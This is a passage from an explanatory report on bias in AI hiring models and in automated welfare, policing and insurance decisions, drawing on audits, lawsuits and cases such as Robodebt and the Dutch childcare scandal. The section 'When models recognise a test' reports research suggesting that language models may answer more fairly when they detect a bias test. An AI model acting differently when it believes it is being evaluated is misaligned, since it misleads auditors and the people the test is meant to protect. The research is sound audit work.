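The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the data are too noisy to establish that the order effect is larger. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), by contrast, found an advantage for coming last when four models compared pairs of résumés, one clearly stronger than the other. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. An applicant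 could lose a place because of where their application appeared in the list, and comparing groups would not reveal it.

### When models recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested for bias may answer more carefully than it would for a real employer. Lukk had each model divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. When the appeals also told different stories, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap rose to $121.

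To test directly whether models recognise bias tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models chose a fairness test for every set of applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. They also chose it for 70% of the disguised sets, in which the applications varied in quality. But they gave the same answer for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast, so the list itself was apparently suggesting the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they called 89% of the undisguised sets bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They never described a request with only one application that way, so the one-at-a-time format that Gao and colleagues used may be fairly hard to recognise as a bias test.

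The models ranked all the applications equally in every undisguised set. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those sets bias tests just as often. The experiment cannot show whether the models gave equal ranks because they recognised a test or because identical applications deserve the same rank. Either way, a perfect result on an undisguised ranking test is very weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, who never submit identical applications.

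### Pay, descriptions and job advertisements

A model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, on 120 real résumés. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they rated women's qualifications higher. But five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, much smaller than the actual gap in the United States. Someone who tested only hiring decisions would have concluded that these models favoured women.

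Another audit found a pay gap of similar size. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

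Besides having different names and pronouns, the male versions of the résumés used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female versions used "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore swapped these descriptions in 300 résumés for four of the models. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by $911 to $1,208 in three models and had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. The male-coded descriptions raised it by $824 to $2,059 in all four models, whatever the name.

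The effect of the descriptions may not be bias, because a technical lead may do a different job from a people manager. But referees often describe women as warm and men as assertive, even when their work is similar. If a model recommends lower pay for people described as warm, women will lose money even if their names are withheld.

Names can also be unreliable cues. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group that each of 504 résumés was meant to suggest. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the white versions, because they usually answered that the group couldn't be determined. A measured difference between Black and white applicants may therefore partly reflect how obvious their ethnicity is.

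Language models can score the same candidates differently depending on the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, asked six small open models to score from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Women scored 7.53 on average for jobs advertised with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", but 6.72 for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Men's scores fell from 7.11 to 6.85, which could be chance. The job titles differed too, but women's scores still fell when the models were given only the descriptions.

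The test for racial bias compared job advertisements that welcomed under-represented candidates with ones for the same jobs that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Average score by type of advertisement | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive wording | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.38 |
| "Cultural fit" wording | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.69 | 6.41 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, so the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had under the inclusive one, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls in score for non-white candidates as a penalty. The experiment is good evidence that wording can change a gap. However, it stated each candidate's race outright, which few applications do, and its largest model had only eight billion parameters, so it is poor evidence of how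 large the gap would be in a commercial system.

Changing the instructions to the model can also affect bias, though not every change does. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the hiring process produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in two ways and found no effect after correcting a flaw in their test. The effect had at first seemed large, with ratings of Black applicants averaging about 0.4 points below those of white applicants under both new wordings, but their schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications. The difference disappeared when they gave every application the same mix of names. A correspondence audit depends on the applications being equal, and even careful researchers can get this wrong.

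### Dialect

A person's way of writing can suggest their race even if a model isn't given their name. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning and asked them to predict what kind of person would say each text. In one pair, the first text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the second began "I am so happy".

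GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, but only negative ones when given the dialect alone. Across the 12 models in the study, the associations with dialect were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans ever recorded in people, including in the 1930s. The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in an invented murder case.

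Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and texts with errors to test whether the models were reacting to non-standard English in general. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against deviations from standard English could adequately explain the results.

The effect has persisted in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about the writers of short texts, such as whether the person was hireable. All 19 answered yes less often when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. Sixteen models also rated the writer as less intelligent.

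In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. The penalty for dialect was about ten times as large as this advantage. Törnberg attributes this to developers correcting the form of bias that auditors most often check. Names still had some less visible effects, with 18 of the 19 models rating people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by six points on average. A model could pass the name test of Gao and colleagues and still rate a Black applicant lower because of how she writes.

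The 30-point figure is probably too high for ordinary writing. Törnberg based it on only 15 pairs of introductions, which he wrote by systematically inserting dialect features. Hofmann and colleagues had found that more dialect features produce stronger stereotypes. Most people also write job applications in standard English, whatever they speak at home. Dialect is more likely to appear in interview transcripts or messages to a benefit agency, so the risk is greatest where a model assesses those.

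Comparing texts side by side can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and standard versions with the same meaning, on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when the models saw both versions together, although other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. Models declared ties in the undisguised name tests, but they have no obvious reason to do so here because two texts in different dialects are never identical.

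Training data may help explain why the effect survives. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. The models that rate answers during post-training also tend to rate standard English higher. Such training can teach a model to avoid insulting a group by name and still lead it to rate the group's speech lower.

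None of these experiments covers people who write in a second language, as Duarte does. The errors these writers make differ from the features of a dialect, so the results for African American English may not apply to them.

### Disability, age and caste

There is much less evidence on other characteristics. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Glazko and others in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé led GPT-4 to rank it lower. This is worrying because an award should help an applicant, but the result concerns one older model. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of experiments on human employers, which found discrimination against disabled and older applicants at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. Models learn from text that people wrote, so there is good reason to test them for bias against both groups.

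The large audits of 2026 hardly tested for bias against older or disabled people. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age, Keita and colleagues gave all versions of a résumé the same age band, and Vohra and Ravikiran varied only names that suggest race and sex. Their results are not evidence that language models treat older or disabled people fairly.

Roy and colleagues tested for caste bias using surnames associated with groups that India's constitution protects. They found no significant overall effect in four open models, but some individual scores differed widely. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a résumé for an IT job, GPT-oss-120b gave it 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although it had given the full résumé 85 under both names. Other large differences were in the opposite direction. With 80 names for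 each résumé, a few extreme pairs are likely by chance, so these differences look more like unstable scoring than caste bias.

### From invented applications to real systems

None of these experiments on language models tested a system that an employer, bank or hospital was using. The models usually received short profiles and minimal instructions, and had to reply with one word or number. A real system has its own instructions, screening rules and cut-offs. Roy and colleagues argue that an organisation should test its whole system, because a result for the underlying model may not apply to that system.

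The direction of the error is hard to predict. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they added realistic context. But when Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, as many working systems do, the advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009. Their test was small and exploratory, and it covered only one domain.

Some hiring software uses a language model to search for the résumés that best match an advertisement, rather than to make a decision. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan that found many of the familiar disparities by race and sex in this kind of search. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that the search in that study favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An employer could therefore buy software whose chatbot has a good audit result,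 while a biased search determines which résumés the chatbot reads.

Testing a model with pairs of candidates who are identical except for a trait such as gender can detect disparate treatment but tends to miss disparate impact. If a model rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap, it will reject both candidates in any pair with that gap. The rule may still exclude many more women than men among real applicants, but detecting this requires data on those applicants.

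A model can also pass a name test without selecting candidates well, for example by advancing everybody or choosing at random. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) proposes adding pairs in which one candidate is better qualified, to check whether the model chooses that candidate. Roy and colleagues used this approach. When they removed three required qualifications from a résumé, models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing qualifications. MiniMax-M3 still shortlisted every version of a software engineer's résumé.

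A small bias could matter more in software than at a single employer. Kline and colleagues found that some firms discriminated much more than others, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a better chance elsewhere. If many employers use the same model, an applicant may face the same bias at each one. At GPT-3.5's rate, a million applications with distinctively Black names would produce about 21,000 fewer interviews than the same applications with white names.

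An employer or agency could learn most by submitting matched test files to its own live system, with its usual instructions and a realistic mix of other applications. Outsiders rarely have that access, although lawsuits such as the one against Workday, which makes screening software, may reveal some data. Outsiders can still send matched applications to employers that use these tools, as Kline and colleagues did with ordinary employers. The replies would show the combined effect of the software and the recruiters, which is what applicants experience, but not which was responsible.

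## How an automated score leads to a lost right

A fraud score harms Ines Duarte only once the benefit agency acts on it. Now that the agency has stopped her payments, she has to prove that she did not commit fraud, perhaps through an appeal that takes longer than her savings will last. Many thousands of real people have lost money or care in much the same way, though the step that caused the most harm varies from case to case.

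### What happens after a flag

Suppose an agency scores a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The score flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so 86% of the flagged claims are honest. The score is still useful, because a flagged claim is about 14 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random.

Even a stricter cut-off can flag more honest people than fraudulent ones. If it caught half of the fraud and flagged only 1% of honest claims, it would produce 5,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about two thirds of the people flagged would be honest.

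How many of them lose money depends on what the agency does next. The cheapest option is to write to everyone it has flagged, demand proof within two weeks and stop paying anyone who doesn't reply. This moves the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant. Suppose that 80% of the fraudulent claimants don't reply, and that 20% of the honest ones don't either, because they have moved, are ill or can't find the papers. Suppose also that the agency clears every honest claimant who replies, and that one in ten of the honest people it cuts off appeals and wins, while the rest don't appeal.

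| Stage | Honest | Fraudulent | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Flagged | 49,500 | 8,000 | 86% |
| Cut off for not replying | 9,900 | 6,400 | 61% |
| Still cut off after appeals | 8,910 | 6,400 | 58% |

Most of the people who don't reply are honest, because most of the people who got the letter were honest. Not replying still looks suspicious, since the fraudulent claimants are four times as likely to do it. The appeals are also misleading, because if only honest people appeal, the agency sees 990 overturned decisions out of 16,300, or 6%, and may conclude that it is nearly always right.

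Replying and appealing are both harder when the agency doesn't give its reasons. If Duarte knew the agency had relied on a sentence about daily walks, she could ask it to check the recording of her interview. A letter about a "routine review" leaves her guessing which facts in her file she needs to prove.

### Debts from a bad calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked the earnings welfare recipients reported against tax office records, without using machine learning. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered the whole year. The scheme spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated any amount above the reported earnings as undeclared income.

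Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and correctly reports no earnings for 13 fortnights on benefits. Their average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, applying that average to each fortnight on benefits produces an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing. Anyone with uneven earnings was at risk, including most people who needed benefits for only part of a year.

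Before Robodebt, officials used averages mainly as a sign that a case needed checking, and they could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt made claimants find the payslips, some of which were several years old. People who did not reply could receive a debt calculated from the average.

Some people appealed and won, but this did not stop the scheme. From 2017 a tribunal ruled against averaged debts in a number of cases. The tribunal did not publish those rulings and the government did not challenge them, so the government avoided defending the method in open court. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded roughly A$750 million and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair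 nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that over two years from 2013, Michigan's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud, with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The system used incomplete data and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and the wording of its notices led people to admit to fraud inadvertently. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

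Gilman argues that individual hearings can't deal with errors on this scale, that they are nearly useless if nobody can see how the system reached its result, and that any remedy comes years late. Robodebt supports the points about scale and delay. It supports the point about transparency less strongly, because a claimant with the right payslips could disprove an averaged debt without knowing how the software worked.

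### Nationality and missing receipts in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials got no information about why an application had a high score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

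Parents under investigation often lost their payments at once and had to prove that they met every condition, such as having paid their own share of the childcare bill. If they could not account for a small part of that share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it considered grossly negligent. Appealing rarely helped, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

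Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and the redress scheme has since recognised more than 30,000 victims. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million. Victims are entitled to at least €30,000, though many have waited years for a decision on their full losses.

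It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Officials investigated many parents without using a score, because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. The model made foreign parents more likely to face a check, but the law on repayment, and the way officials and judges applied it, turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. An unbiased model would have spread those debts more evenly across nationalities.

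### Fewer hours of care in Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, and Arkansas paid for a carer to help her get out of bed, wash and eat. Until 2016, a nurse decided how many hours of care each person needed. The state then introduced a scoring system that used about 60 answers from an assessment to place each person in a category with a set number of hours. The new system cut Dobbs's care from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

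The nurse who assessed her could not explain the cut, because the software had produced the number. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain the reductions. Without an explanation, a person can argue on appeal only that they need more care, not that the state misapplied its own rules.

Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case revealed errors in the software. One version did not properly account for diabetes, and a mistake in how the system handled cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. Nobody who received only a number could have found either mistake. In 2018 a state court struck the system down, for the narrower reason that Arkansas had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The state introduced a different assessment the following year.

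The case for the change was reasonable, since two nurses might give the same person different hours, and some people got more hours under the new system. But a person who loses 24 hours of care a week can't wait two years for a court to rule. Dobbs had to cope without that help in the meantime, and a later ruling couldn't replace the care she had missed.

### South Africa's bank checks

In South Africa, people who challenged an automated refusal faced the same checks again on appeal. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. The checks covered bank accounts and government databases. Any deposit could count as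 income, even a loan or money held for somebody else.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, out of an estimated target group of 18.3 million. The income limit also changed, so the fall doesn't measure wrongful refusals. The number has since risen to about 8 million. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) puts the limit at R624 a month, below the food poverty line of R855, so one small loan could disqualify someone who could not afford enough food.

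The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court ruled several of them unconstitutional (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that he ordered the government to accept applications in person and to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income. He also found the bank and database checks unlawful, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (IEJ, 2026).

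allAfrica reports that the High Court also objected to the appeals process because it repeated the same faulty checks. If a database still lists someone in a job she lost last year, checking it again will produce another refusal. The claimants say that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. If the 33% is even roughly right, it is much more likely that appeals failed because they checked nothing new than because almost every refusal was correct. Both figures come from one side of the case.

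The government defended the system before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. Its lawyer said that the system includes about 15 million people and that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". According to Damons, he acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that they could appeal and have the information corrected. The defence therefore depends on a working appeals process. When the judges asked why staff could not help people without phones at the agency's offices, the government pointed to self-help kiosks, email assistance and call centres.

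The Treasury warned that the changes the claimants want could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is a poor guide to the cost of correcting database errors. The court had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), and the people the checks wrongly excluded are still waiting for redress.

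### Britain's disputed fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning fraud model with more safeguards, and people disagree about whether it harms anyone. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first payment. The model has scored these requests since 2021. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses whether the model is fair, using requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The table gives some of its results as ratios, so 2 means twice as likely.

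| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Flags on foreign nationals were correct about as often as flags on British nationals, which is the kind of equality that COMPAS's developer defended. But the model flagged foreign nationals' requests 2.27 times as often, so their requests were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. For people aged 55 to 65, the model did worse by both measures. The DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it.

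The DWP treats a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. It was therefore satisfied with the results for couples, even though flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single people. If more than about a fifth of the flags on single claimants are correct, couples are more likely than single people to get a wrongful flag. The DWP published only ratios, so outsiders can't check this.

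The main defence of the model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances is that staff make every decision. They don't see the score or know that the model sent them the case, and their workload includes some low-risk requests chosen at random. This should reduce automation bias considerably. When staff approve a flagged request, the median delay is one day. A refusal doesn't end the person's Universal Credit claim, and they can ask for an advance again.

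Some of the best support for the DWP comes from Foxglove, a campaign group that spent three years preparing a possible legal challenge over an algorithm it thought targeted disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that caseworkers do not see the risk score and that the group could not prove that the algorithm decided any claims.

The DWP also removed what was probably the most harmful step, pausing payments while staff reviewed a high score. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes this practice. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official, Neil Couling, told MPs that it was no longer routine, after complaints from claimants and elected representatives. An adviser quoted by Big Issue said that suspensions by the DWP's review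 team could last for months and were devastating whether a person or a machine was behind them.

But the defence is incomplete. The one-day median doesn't show how long the longest delays were, and it leaves out honest people whose requests staff wrongly refused. Those refusals count as correct flags, because the DWP treats the staff's decision as the truth. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP could test, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

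The model's benefits also look modest. In a letter to MPs, the DWP said that in three years staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, which saved less than £5 million. It credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, notes that the DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. The DWP's public record of the model withholds information in 17 fields because, the department says, publishing it could help criminals.

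The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records that the IMA closed the matter in August without further action. After a site visit and discussions that covered classified information, the IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor and that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. This is good evidence against disparate treatment of the Dutch kind, but it doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, which could arise from other inputs that correlate with nationality. Outsiders also cannot examine the classified evidence.

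The DWP is now testing AI on higher-stakes decisions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that a model is helping to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and that staff still make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether someone is receiving the right amount, too much or too little. Researchers have warned that the new selection method could disadvantage some claimants. An error here could affect the benefit a person lives on, which is worse than a short delay to an advance.

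A month before the report, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the new test, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the reply included no figures on how either model treats different groups.

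### Unusual households in Denmark

Denmark's benefits agency uses dozens of models to look for fraud. In *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty International examined several of them. One is used to find people who claim as single but may live with a partner, partly by searching for unusual living arrangements. Another takes account of ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

Amnesty argues that these models put some people at greater risk of investigation for reasons unrelated to fraud. For example, a disabled person may live apart from a spouse because of care needs, and migrant families more often have several generations in one home. Amnesty concluded that the system creates a barrier to benefits for disabled people, people on low incomes and migrants, as Computer Weekly reports. The Danish agency rejects the criticism. Amnesty relied on interviews and partly redacted documents,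 which are good evidence of how the models could discriminate, but it did not have the error rates for each group that would show how often they do.

### A face match in Detroit

The same sequence can deprive people of their liberty. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a blurry image from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The software compares a face with millions of photos and ranks the closest ones. If it wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, a search of ten million photos will produce about ten false matches, and the thief's photo may not be among those searched.

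A match was only a lead, according to a warning in the police's own paperwork. To confirm it, officers put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked him. Her choice only appeared to be independent confirmation, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and she was choosing whoever most resembled that man in the same video. Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

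Prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Williams is Black, as are most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a face match. Tests have found that many face recognition systems have higher false match rates for Black faces.

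### Health insurers and unused appeals

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns the last step, the appeal. The families of two patients who have died allege that the company relied on a model called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care before the patients were ready to go home. According to the complaint, patients won more than 90% of appeals against such refusals, but only about 0.2% appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

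Patients win 90% of appeals, but those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower. Still, if so few patients appeal, the insurer has little financial reason to correct its errors. An elderly patient recovering from a fall may have to leave the nursing home or pay for it herself while she appeals.

### One model used by many organisations

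A person wrongly refused by one employer can apply to the next, but that helps less if the next one uses the same model. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the share of applicants rejected by all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or 32 out of 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off and see the same application, it is 20,000 out of 100,000. The employers make the same number of errors in both cases, but with a shared model the same people suffer all of them.

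Real employers will usually fall somewhere in between, because they set different requirements and a model's answers can vary at random. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much systems' errors overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased this ratio, even when the systems were separate.

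Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem either. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial services that recognise speech, images and text. All the available services failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and when one service became more accurate, these shared failures rarely fell by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

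There is fairly strong evidence that models make similar errors, but much weaker evidence that job applicants are losing every opportunity as a result. The best-known case is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him, which he attributes to discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday denies discrimination and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. One would expect a hundred rejections from a shared biased model, but they could also have other causes, and only the employers' and Workday's records can establish the cause.

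A shared model could still be fairer than the recruiters it replaces, who may also have biases in common, but it may not be best for every firm to use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if competing firms all adopt the same algorithm, their hiring decisions can become worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. When firms judge candidates independently, one may spot a good candidate whom another overlooks.

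Sharing records can have the same effect as sharing a model. Gilman points out that an accusation of fraud can remain in databases for life, and that some of the people MiDAS falsely accused could not get homes or jobs because of their damaged credit. The Dutch tax authority listed about 270,000 people for possible signs of fraud, often without proper grounds, and passed information from the list to other public bodies. Someone in Duarte's position already has no other benefit agency to turn to. If the flag on her file also reaches her landlord or bank, winning her appeal will restore her payments, but she will still have to correct the error everywhere else it was sent.

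## Reducing bias in models and decisions

An agency that finds bias in a score can change what the model predicts, the data it is trained on, the training method, or the cut-off used for decisions. It can also look for a different model that performs equally well. Any of these changes can narrow one gap between groups while widening another.

### Five ways to change a score

Choosing a better target for a model to predict is often the most useful change. In the hospital programme, predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, without using race as an input. Ines Duarte's agency could similarly predict deliberate fraud instead of overpayments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past claims from native speakers led to overpayments, compared with 80 of 1,000 from people who write in a second language. Staff reread the files and judge that 30 overpayments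 in each group were deliberate. A model trained on overpayments would rate second-language writers as 60% riskier, while one trained on deliberate fraud would rate the two groups equally. The agency would have to pay for the rereading, and the staff's judgments about intent could also be biased.

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. For each combination of group and outcome, the agency works out how many cases there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, then divides that by the actual number to get each case's weight. The table shows this for 100 invented cases, half of them overpaid.

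| | Group A, overpaid | Group A, correct | Group B, overpaid | Group B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Weighted cases | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

After weighting, half of each group's cases are overpaid, so group membership no longer predicts the outcome. This corrects investigators' bias if they had been harsher on group A, but if group A really did have more overpayments, the model wrongly learns that the groups' rates are equal.

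Constraining training means penalising a model for a gap between groups as well as for its errors. The training process then minimises

error rate + λ × gap

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has a 10% error rate and a 12-point gap in false positive rates, and another has an 11% error rate and a 4-point gap. With λ = 0, the first wins. With λ = 0.25, the totals are 13 and 12, so the second wins. Somebody has to choose λ, and that choice is a decision about how many extra errors a smaller gap is worth.

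An agency can set a different cut-off for each group without changing how it scores claims. In the earlier invented test of 200 claims, a 60% cut-off wrongly flagged 40% of the correct claims in group A and 17% of those in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 50% raises its rate of wrongly flagged claims to 34%, which closes most of the gap, and catches 12 more overpayments. But it also wrongly flags 12 more people in group B, and nobody in group A is better off.

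Finally, the agency can search for a model that is about as accurate but has less disparity. Many combinations of inputs predict about equally well, and they don't all make errors about the same people. If the agency trains 50 versions and the most accurate is 84.0% accurate with a 12-point gap, it may find another that is 83.8% accurate with a 5-point gap. It should check that model on new data, because the smallest of 50 measured gaps is probably small partly by luck. Disparate-impact law gives American employers another reason to do this search.

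### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on a real welfare model, and outsiders could check the results. City caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to do the first screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

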